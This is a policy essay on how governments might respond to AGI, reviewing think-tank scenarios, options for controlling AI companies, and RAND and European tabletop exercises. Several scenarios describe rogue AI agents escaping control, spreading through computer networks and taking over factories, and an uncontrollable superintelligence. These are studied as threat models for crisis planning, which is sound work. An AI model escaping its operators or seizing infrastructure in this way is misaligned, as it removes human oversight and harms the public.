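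Publishing a plan for preventive action is also risky, because the rival can read it. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in China's state-run Global Times, described the CNAS study as close to official Washington and warned that its ideas could become policy. In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, China fears that it is falling permanently behind and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan. Chinese leaders who also expected an attack on their data centres would have another reason to act early.

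### The view from Canada

Canada could neither win a race to AGI nor take over the companies leading it. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the five futures for 2030 that the participants considered.

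In "AI Stall", capabilities barely improve, and governments should promote adoption and strengthen their cyber defences. In "Precarious Precipice", advanced AI falls short of AGI but gradually displaces people from decisions, so governments have to manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. The other three scenarios involve superintelligence. In "Hypercompetition", two or more controllable superintelligences create a risk of extremely fast AI-driven war. In "Hyperpower", a single controllable superintelligence creates a risk of global tyranny, and in "Rogue ASI", an uncontrollable one threatens humanity's existence. The proposed response to all three is international cooperation.

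"Hyperpower" resembles "The New '90s", in which one country controls the most advanced AI and decides who may use it. RAND lists this outcome among the good ones for the United States, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat it as a danger whichever country has control. The studies disagree because they consider different parties' interests, so better forecasts of the technology wouldn't settle the disagreement.

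The Ottawa recommendations, which give a middle power's view, go further than those in the American studies. They call on governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. If the United States and China refused to cooperate, other countries would draft the foundations of an agreement that the two could join later. Participants also considered what would happen without a treaty, and raised the idea of agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation to make escalation more predictable.

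The workshop is limited evidence of what Canadian officials believe. Much of the account of the scenarios comes from a background paper that participants received in advance. The organisers also chose futures that would bring out neglected risks, so the presence of superintelligence in three of the five doesn't indicate how likely it is. Including a stall is still valuable, because it helps a government identify measures that would be worthwhile even if AGI never came, such as stronger cyber defences. Preparations to bomb data centres would not meet that test. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also includes plateaus in capability among its five European scenarios, although its publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, expects that wider use of existing AI would be enough to disrupt society.

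### Degrees of control over AI companies

In "The New '90s", the US government "directly controls" development while companies remain its partners. Pavel and colleagues don't specify whether it exercises that control through contracts, compulsion or ownership of the companies, each of which needs different legal powers and staff.

Voluntary cooperation requires the least legislation. Companies share information or accept outside auditors, as they agreed to do in the White House accord of September 2026. But they can stop cooperating when it becomes expensive, and the government needs people who understand what the companies tell it.

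Testing gives officials their own evidence. CNAS's proposal to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems would require access to unreleased models, secure computers and well-paid specialists. Companies can grant access voluntarily, but a lasting testing requirement would need an act of Congress. Testing is also of little use unless someone has the power to act on a bad result.

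Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose a licensing system in which developers would need authorisation before building AI systems above certain capability thresholds. Scientists would estimate the benefits and risks, and a political process would decide how much risk to accept. In the United States, this would require a new statute and an agency able to judge a model's capabilities before it is trained, which is much harder than testing a finished model. It would also require cooperation abroad, or the most dangerous projects might move elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went beyond licensing in September 2026 with a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is listed in the references for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

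The Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' and direct scarce materials to national defence. President Biden also used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests, and Trump revoked that executive order in 2025. The merger in AI 2027 stretches the act much further, and courts might well reject that use of it if one of the companies sued. Officials would also need to know which chips and data centres to redirect, and how to do so without stopping the work they wanted to speed up.

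A joint project would pool public money and private expertise. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It recommended multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. These measures are milder than the name, which suggests a government laboratory like the one that built the atomic bomb. Private companies could carry out the whole programme without changing owners. Congress would have to provide the money and the contracting authority, and the government would need officials who could supervise the work and protect it from spies. The commission assumed that the United States should reach AGI first, so its proposal covers how to race but does little to help a president decide whether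 the country should race at all.

Nationalisation would give the government ownership, or at least full control. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) imagines the US government using emergency powers to seize OpenAI and similar systems in 2027, after China announces its own AGI. A real president would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A lawful takeover would probably need a new statute and compensation for the owners. The government would then have the model weights and the chips, but it would still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

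Congress would be unlikely to approve a licensing system or a takeover in a crisis of only a few weeks. A president who had to act quickly would more likely use contracts, pressure on chief executives and the Defense Production Act, even if advisers thought another arrangement would be safer.

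## Exercises with officials: a Chinese bid for AGI and a Chinese cyber lead

Stokes wanted the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. RAND had already been running similar exercises, in which analysts and current and former officials play the president's cabinet. In one scenario, "Two Moonshots", China starts a crash programme to build AGI. In another, "Cyber Surprise", China has an AI that repairs Chinese networks so fast that American spies lose access to them.

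### How the exercises work

RAND has used the method for decades. Its researchers first put players through "The Day After" crises to study nuclear proliferation, then adapted the format to information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they ran a fictional conflict between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went.

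RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are two-hour simulations of the Principals Committee. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, and the 10 to 16 players usually take cabinet posts. Smith and colleagues call this light roleplay. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to behave like the real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Apart from the events in the briefing, the players assume that politics, foreign relations and the weaknesses of American networks are the same as today.

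Each exercise has two turns. After the expert's first briefing, the facilitator takes the players through their objectives, the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences. The group repeats this after the second briefing, and the facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to consider what could have prevented it.

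Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can run the same scenario with many different groups. A notetaker records each discussion, and analysts who watched compare the notes across runs. They look for the judgments that decided what players recommended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (plans written in advance for a particular kind of crisis) that players found missing. The findings are therefore the analysts' summary of many arguments and don't show what share of officials would back each option. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to their scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. They plan to wait for more runs before judging which policies are best.

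In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players a run. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In April 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covered ten runs of a scenario about an AI-made virus, with 119 players. By July 2026, RAND put the total at "hundreds" of simulations.

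The published reports overlap, so adding up their figures would count some games twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 from April 2025 to May 2026, but both include a scenario called "Business and Civil Society". European governments have tried the method too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

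### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six runs of the exercise. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about twice the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, scaled to today's economy. In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the US government that it has passed a performance threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

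In both turns the players had to act on a technical claim they couldn't check. Chinese leaders can set a 12-month deadline without knowing whether their engineers can meet it, and a company that wants government support has a reason to call its system AGI. So the players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims itself. They also wanted an agreed framework for dealing with AI companies before the technology became more powerful.

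If the company's claim is true, the United States is already ahead of the Chinese programme, and protecting the system from theft becomes more urgent than speeding up research. If it is false, the president might give public money to a company that exaggerated, and might tell Beijing that America has AGI when it doesn't. Chinese leaders who believed him could then take risks to catch up.

The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Each remedy assumes a different technical bottleneck. More money doesn't help much if a company is waiting for power stations, and neither money nor power helps if it lacks a research idea. Sharing classified data also carries a security risk, because if Chinese spies have penetrated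 the laboratories, as *America's Superintelligence Project* warns, the government could be handing its secrets to China.

The players' most consequential disagreement was about first-mover advantage, a lasting strategic gain for whichever state reaches a capability first. They debated exactly how the United States would be in danger if China reached AGI before an American company did. Their answers determined how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make conflict with China more likely. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a lead in AGI would last and what whoever held it would gain in the long run.

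Suppose, using invented numbers, that a package of emergency spending and sabotage would raise the chance that the United States gets AGI first by 20 percentage points, and the chance of war with China by five. The package is worthwhile only if the benefit of getting AGI first is more than a quarter of the harm a war would do. If there is only a 50% chance that the advantage lasts, and a temporary advantage is worth nothing, the benefit of a lasting advantage would have to be more than half the harm of a war. Two players could therefore agree about the intelligence, the odds of war and its harm, and still give the president opposite advice because they disagree about whether the advantage would last.

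RAND has since published *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a framework for telling temporary gains from an advantage that reinforces itself. An AGI would give its owner the second kind if it sped up research enough to widen the lead every month. But the gap may close within months if the country behind can copy the model or learn from its outputs. A president would probably have to guess which was happening, since the evidence would come from a system that had only just appeared.

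The players' views on first-mover advantage and their definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. Those who believed in the advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues treat bypassing them as a departure from how Washington works, but it is less of a departure under Trump, whose secretaries already carry out some decisions without any committee discussing them first.

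The aggressive response could also make the race worse. If American officials rush because they believe the winner takes everything, Chinese officials have more reason to believe it too. Frelinger and Mueller propose giving priority to measures that avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This strategy is attractive to an official who can't tell whether a lead would last.

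The players also had to weigh the risk of falling behind China against the risk AI itself poses to humanity. Those more worried about China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an entente, or lasting understanding, with China. An entente would be a bad deal if China kept racing in secret, so this group also needed a way to verify what Chinese laboratories were doing. Racing does nothing to solve the safety problem and leaves less time to work on it.

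In RAND's games about economic disruption, players who considered speeding up AI adoption to keep pace with China had to weigh the risk of unrest at home. AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could support them. Slowing down risked falling behind economically and geopolitically, and RAND reports that the players found no easy answer.

### Cyber Surprise

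In March 2026, RAND reported on "Cyber Surprise", an exercise in which US intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO that can analyse code, write it and repair its weaknesses. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the exercise's six sessions, held in 2025. As LING MAO comes online, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks because the AI is fixing the flaws they had been using. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its chip factories and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The attackers might be the Chinese state, an AI that its Chinese operators no longer control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

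The players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to exploit whatever access the United States still had before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared that China was gaining a lasting advantage and thought this could justify risking retaliation.

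If a fifth of the remaining American access disappeared every day, only about 21% would be left after a week. Cautious officials normally ask for more time and better information, but an official who spent that week establishing who was behind the attacks might then know whom to hit and have few ways left to do it.

But "use it" could mean several incompatible things. Sabotage would probably alert the Chinese to the access and end it, and a failed attempt to steal the model could do the same. Watching quietly would preserve the access until LING MAO found it, and might be the only way to learn what LING MAO could do. The players badly needed to know this because they had no reliable intelligence about its capabilities. They also didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed. If an American company were two months from a similar system, the United States could soon repair its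 own networks at the same speed, and the Chinese advantage would look much less permanent.

Retaliation makes sense only if China carried out the attacks, but sabotage might appeal to a player even if it didn't, since LING MAO is closing off American access either way. In the first part of the crisis, though, China has only repaired its own computers. Every government wants to do this, and Chinese leaders would see an American attack in response as unprovoked. A player could answer that an AI able to find and fix weaknesses in Chinese software could also find them in American software, and that the United States might not get proof of the danger until it was attacked. Both sides would then have a reason to see the other's defensive measures as threatening.

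If LING MAO had escaped its operators' control, sabotage could hit the people trying to contain it. RAND includes "Cyber Surprise" in its synthesis of games about loss of control because of this possibility. If a third party were responsible, an American strike on China could start a conflict between two countries that had not attacked each other. Players who favoured escalation therefore had to be fairly confident who the attackers were, or think the loss of access was serious enough to justify escalation whoever was responsible.

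They were less sure how to bring in allies. Players repeatedly argued that governments needed playbooks for coordinating with allies, protecting critical infrastructure and managing economic disruption, and would otherwise be improvising under extreme pressure. A plan for allies would have to settle how much to disclose. Taiwan is under attack and would want to know what Washington knows, but explaining how the United States discovered LING MAO could reveal American operations inside Chinese networks. Keeping quiet would protect what remains of those operations, but it would mean asking other governments to support retaliation on evidence they hadn't seen. LING MAO is closing the access anyway, which weakens the argument for secrecy.

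Players in another China scenario had similar difficulties. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven runs, between June 2025 and April 2026, of a game in which China exploits American anger about AI and jobs through a propaganda campaign, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. They considered cooperation with allies essential, but the means of attributing such attacks jointly didn't yet exist. State and local officials might also encounter the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

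### How far the players resemble a real cabinet

Many of the players were analysts. Of the 50 players Smith and colleagues list for the four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents, only 17 had worked in government as principals or staff, and 11 of those were in the same run. The players in "Cyber Surprise" were RAND analysts and outside experts, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, and former senior security officials joined only some of the sessions. The players' readiness to escalate is therefore better evidence about Washington's national-security professionals than about cabinet members. It still matters, because people like these write the options that cabinet members see, and some will hold senior posts in later administrations.

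RAND's designers also helped to create the disagreement in "Two Moonshots". In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview published five months before the exercise report, Jim Mitre explained that a Manhattan Project for AGI might provoke China to race, while a moratorium might let China get ahead. He had written the underlying paper with Joel Predd, who later became lead author of the exercise report. Players given a scenario about a Chinese crash programme and an American company with AGI were bound to argue about this trade-off. The same caution applies to the long lists of missing capabilities and playbooks, because the notetakers were looking for them, including ones that players only implied.

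The link between players' beliefs and their recommendations is more informative. It seems likely to hold for real officials, because it requires only that they act on their beliefs. A secretary of defense who thinks AGI gives a permanent advantage will probably accept more risk than one who thinks it gives a few months' lead. The exercises can't show how many secretaries hold either belief, or whether the president would listen to them.

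The players' boldness is harder to interpret, because RAND writes the second turn in advance. A group that recommends sabotaging LING MAO never has to deal with a Chinese response to that decision. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave its players an opponent. Its *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

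Some of the attacks in that exercise caused immediate disruption, while others seemed intended to preserve access for later use. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse, according to Defense One (2026). The organisers asked reporters to leave the room so that the lawmakers and their staff could speak more candidly. Politicians evidently expect that what they say in a game could hurt them, and a retired official or a think-tank analyst has less to lose. Real cabinet members would have to consider their careers and the president's opinion of them, which might make them more cautious than RAND's players, or more eager to agree with the president.

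RAND's players also start with a briefing and a set of options from their staffs, which the Trump administration's depleted NSC might not be able to provide. And they were willing to spend two hours on a game about AGI. To find officials for the rogue-AI scenario, Smith and colleagues looked first in offices that dealt with AI policy, then in other national-security agencies and among policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Some of Trump's cabinet, by contrast, might share his scorn for warnings about AI and dismiss a report that China expected AGI within a year, and their meeting could end before anyone agreed that there was a crisis.

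## Exercises with officials: AI-caused attacks, a pandemic and criminal misuse

Even a government that had dismissed warnings about AI would have to respond once people had died. One of RAND's scenarios opens with a deadly cyberattack, and another begins after an AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic. In a third set of exercises, European officials deal with criminals exploiting an AI model that their own government helped fund.

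### A cyberattack with several suspects

In "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025, the Principals Committee meets after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

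Smith and colleagues report that the choice between confronting China and seeking its help depended on who the attacker was, which players in all four runs argued about in the first turn. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war that required a forceful response. They wanted a broad international coalition against terrorists, preferably with China in it, and they wanted China's help immediately against a rogue AI, before the agents spread further.

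An example with invented numbers shows how sure a president would need to be before confronting China over an attack. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI. Confronting China when the AI was responsible causes 100 units of harm, because the United States risks war with an innocent country while the AI agents keep spreading. Cooperating with China when China was responsible causes 50, because the attacker gains time and learns about American defences. The right choice causes no extra harm. If *p* is the probability that China was responsible, the expected harm is 100(1 − *p*) from confrontation and 50*p* from cooperation. Confrontation is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At even odds, the president should cooperate, with an expected harm of 25.

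Knowing for certain who did it would avoid that harm, so the president should wait for the answer if waiting does less than 25 units of harm. If each day of delay does 5 units, the total reaches 25 after five days, but in the exercise the answer takes a week. If emergency measures reduce the daily harm to 2 units, a week's wait does 14 units of harm and is worthwhile.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In the example, the fear of another attack makes each day's delay riskier, so a president who knew very little about the attack would have strong reasons both to wait and to act.

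Learning that an AI was responsible would not tell the players who had built or owned the agents, or whether the attack was an accident, and they wanted to know both. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, China would be to blame, but it would also know more about them than anyone else. If they had come from an American company, like the agents that hacked into other companies' systems in 2026, the president would be asking Beijing to help with an American accident. Chinese leaders, whose own networks would probably be under attack, might not believe it was an accident.

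RAND's designers wanted to study loss of control, so they gave the players a firm answer after a week. A real president might have to act on an estimate that stayed at 60% for months. "Cyber Surprise" is more realistic in this respect, because its players never find out who was behind the attacks.

### What to do before the answer comes

The players called some measures "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever the attacker was. These were strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Measures like these would reduce the harm done by each day of waiting in the example above.

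The term "no-regret" is a little optimistic, because isolating a data centre also cuts off the businesses and hospitals that depend on it. The players asked for estimates of the economic and social harm their emergency measures would do. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems but didn't know which those were, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors because they had nothing better.

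The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help at short notice from the companies that make and run them. If a Chinese company had made some of them, Washington could need that company's help while accusing China of the attack. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since the attack might have compromised the software, but players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch in every vehicle would also be an obvious target for future attackers.

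Players worried that China or another state would take advantage of the confusion, and they asked for ways to deter this. In all four runs they also wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with rogue AI, opened in advance so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. Having both could partly spare the president from choosing between confronting China and cooperating with it. He could put forces on alert, tell Chinese leaders privately that he wasn't accusing them, and send them technical evidence about the agents. This would work only if those leaders trusted the message more than they feared the alert.

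### Fighting the agents

Once the players knew about the rogue agents, every group wanted to attack them, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The agents didn't communicate, so players had to guess their goals. Players also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and some wanted to capture copies of the agents for study.

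Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. Finance, food supply and health care would need backup systems set up before the crisis. Some players in every run argued that defending against AI would require AI, so they wanted a plan to continue AI research and development during an attack. Doing this while isolating data centres would be hard, because the developers would need some of the same computers. The government would have to decide which data centres to keep running and find out whether the agents were already inside them.

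All four groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need good public messaging.

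### Officials and analysts

The 17 officials and 33 analysts who played "Robot Insurgency" were unevenly divided among the four runs. All 11 players in the fourth run were officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The officials included former deputy secretaries, who in a real crisis would normally send options to the Principals Committee rather than sit on it.

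The findings that appeared in every run are therefore the most reliable. The group made up entirely of officials and the one made up almost entirely of analysts both worried about attribution, wanted to shut down selected systems, and thought dealing with a rogue AI would require China's help. But all four groups worked from nearly the same briefing and staff options, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The argument about civilians came up in only two runs, and Smith and colleagues don't say which, so it may reflect the views of junior analysts rather than those of people who have held office.

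Smith and colleagues are considering a version of the exercise in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. This would be a good test of whether attribution is as important as the players thought. If it is, knowing the attacker early should change what they recommend. Any players who still disagreed about China would presumably be disagreeing about something else, such as how much risk of war to accept.

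### A pandemic that began by accident

"Viral Uplift" had 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus gets out by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Knowing where the virus came from would still matter, but retaliation would be less useful than after a deliberate attack, because threatening it doesn't prevent accidents.

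According to Shenk and colleagues, the players' recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI mainly helps people who could already have built a biological weapon, intelligence agencies have a fairly short list of suspects to watch. If AI gives many others that ability, the list becomes too long to watch. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states who might misuse them. The two debates are closely connected because a government that can't watch every potential attacker has more reason to restrict the models.

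The players in Shenk and colleagues' exercise judged that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, according to a summary of the study on the website ThinkTankWeekly. They consistently prioritized resilience, meaning more medical countermeasures, partnerships with private companies, and better detection of threats. This makes sense in the scenario, where the virus is already spreading when the players meet and several states and groups are already pursuing the technology. New restrictions couldn't take back the virus or a model that others had copied. Detection and treatment would help against any outbreak, including a natural one.

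Suppose, hypothetically, that each group with the technology has a 1% chance per year of causing a release, independently of the others. The chance of at least one release in a year is then about 18% with 20 groups and over 99% with 500. If restrictions and policing cut each group's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 500 groups would fall to about 39%, which is much lower but still far too high for a government to neglect preparing for an outbreak. The players likewise saw a need both to restrict access and to pursue malicious actors, and they named disease surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

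The players also had to consider what they would lose by restricting the models, which help scientists and companies with legitimate work, possibly including treatments for the pandemic. They also had to decide when a state or group's pursuit of such weapons would justify escalation. An early strike might stop a weapons programme, but it could also be an attack on another country over research that turned out to be medical.

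A biosecurity strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, separately from the exercises, partly resolves the debate about models and actors by distinguishing between types of attackers. Cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop one person with little money or training. A state or a well-funded group can get around such barriers, but higher costs or the risk of being caught may deter it. Three of the strategy's nine measures restrict dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of products and customers. Three more aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks, and the last two detect misuse and share warning signs.

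RAND is more hopeful about prevention than the players were, but it describes measures governments could put in place before a crisis, some of which would take years to build. Several would also be much less effective if the United States acted alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran its own exercise on an AI-enabled pandemic and likewise found many points where governments could intervene to reduce the risk of an attack. Its fictional pandemic was an act of terrorism, and some of those interventions would do little to prevent an accident at a laboratory with permission to do the work.

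### When the government has backed the company

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, designed the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France to give senior officials practice with AI risks. Each group of 15 to 20 faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the scenario, the government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

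Shamir and colleagues found that this support made the cabinet's decision much harder. To act against the developer, which was a strategic asset, ministers would have to admit that their own oversight had failed and accept political and economic damage. If they waited, they could hope that the attacks would remain manageable. The officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and afterwards they wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. Thresholds would save time in any crisis, but they would be especially useful here because ministers who have backed a company have a motive to keep deciding that the situation isn't yet bad enough to act.

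The officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves. They depended on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and had reason to make reassuring. The government would also prefer good news, because bad news would embarrass the ministers who had paid for the model. An independent testing body would help only if it could report bad results without the approval of the department that funded the company.

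The officials thought that a government could also use funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. This works best if the contract requires disclosure from the start. During a crisis, a threat to withdraw the money is less credible, because withdrawing it would damage the state's own investment and might leave the company unable to fix the problem.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The government loses whatever leverage it had, because criminals can run the new model without anyone's permission. Restricting FlowGPT now looks almost pointless, and the company could fairly complain that restrictions would hurt it while criminals switched models.

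That would have been a weaker argument against acting in the first turn. If the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as Barry estimates, restricting a closed model could give defenders about half a year to strengthen their systems. Whether that is worth the cost to the company depends on how much defenders could do in that time. The officials realised they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they might have spent much of the half-year finding out what needed protection.

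### What Americans and Europeans asked for

| Subject | American players in "Robot Insurgency" | European players in the FlowGPT exercises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First question | Who attacked us? | Is this a national crisis? |
| Understanding the AI | Rapid analysis, by the government or with AI companies | Tests that don't depend on the developer |
| Companies | Ways to work together quickly, including on shutdowns | Regular information, with public money as leverage |
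| Infrastructure | Targeted shutdowns and backup systems | Reviews of weaknesses before a crisis |
| The public | Messaging plans, with no agreement on what civilians should do | Specific advice for those most at risk |
| Other countries | A back channel to China and ways to deter opportunists | Multilateral arrangements that can start quickly |

Much of this contrast comes from the scenarios. Participants in "Robot Insurgency" did not need to ask whether 26 deaths and attacks on the power supply were a national crisis. The Europeans knew that criminals were responsible, so they had less need to discuss retaliation against a state. American officials might well ask for thresholds too if RAND gave them the FlowGPT scenario.

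The two groups saw AI companies differently. The Americans treated them mainly as a source of expertise that the government lacked. The Europeans needed that expertise too, but in their scenario they also had to ask whether they could trust what the company told them. The American players in "Two Moonshots" faced a similar problem when they had to judge a company's claim to have built AGI. After its games on economic disruption, RAND also recommends that governments evaluate frontier systems themselves instead of relying on what laboratories report. Those games had players from the United States, Europe and Asia, so the demand for independent evaluation doesn't come only from the FlowGPT story.

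Both groups wanted to arrange international cooperation in advance, because negotiations would be too slow once a crisis had begun. The Europeans debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help more countries defend themselves but could teach an adversary how the attacks worked. The Americans who wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI would have faced the same choice.

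The European evidence is thinner. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers only 17 of the hundreds of games that RAND has run. The FlowGPT scenario also gives European governments the advantage of a domestic frontier company, which they mostly lack. In a real crisis, the model would more likely be American or Chinese. A European cabinet would then have no embarrassing investment to protect, but it would also have no funding to withdraw and less chance of seeing the developer's tests. It might lose access to the AI it needed for its own defence, as foreign users lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

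## Repeated games of the race between states and companies

In RAND's games, all the players represent one government and respond to events written in advance. Other researchers have built games in which people also play the rival state and the companies, so whoever plays the president finds out how opponents with their own plans react to a threat, a treaty offer or a theft.

### How Intelligence Rising works

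Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started developing one of these games, Intelligence Rising, in 2017. In the first version, players played powerful actors and could attempt anything they liked, according to *Intelligence Rising* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Each turn covered two years, and an expert facilitator told players the results of their actions. The designers later added rules so that people with less expertise could play and run the game.

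*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version with rules. Two teams play states, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each team has a budget and scores for "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power". Every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a new law to a military attack, and decides how to divide its AI research. All the teams commit to their choices at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions or research secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using the scores and some judgment.

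Research in the game follows two paths, one towards AI that understands language and the world, the other towards AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New applications along the way cause harmful side effects, called "concerns", which teams can reduce through policy actions. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everybody loses.

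Suppose the Chinese team thinks an American company is close to the fourth level. It publicly offers Washington a treaty limiting research, and secretly tries to steal the company's work. The American team accepts the treaty and uses its second action to subsidise chip factories. The facilitator compares China's cyber power with the company's defences and rules that the theft fails and the company notices. On the next turn, the Americans have to decide whether to keep a treaty with a country that tried to steal from an American company while negotiating. They have two actions, and may also have to deal with a wave of unemployment. If a turn still covers two years, an American president gets four policy actions per term.

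A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter "just [don't] work".

### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They relied on what three facilitators, including Gruetzemacher, remembered and concluded. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions about the games, and the three then grouped the answers in a session led by a colleague who had not facilitated. The facilitators had filled in a form about events soon after play for only 17 of the games.

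In most games, the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan for it. Governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared, and their policies were often too conventional to stay relevant for long. Espionage was widespread, which made the companies' cybersecurity very important. States and companies tended to form blocs along national lines. International agreements emerged but were fragile. Axios, drawing on the team's work, reported that companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that believed they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the games' designers have become more worried about this over time.

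All of this sounds plausible, and some of it resembles what has happened since. But the governments were slow partly because of the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Each government has two actions a turn, so one that spends both on existing problems can't prepare for new ones. The games also showed that players usually failed to avoid this, even though many of them knew a lot about AI and had probably heard that governments should act early.

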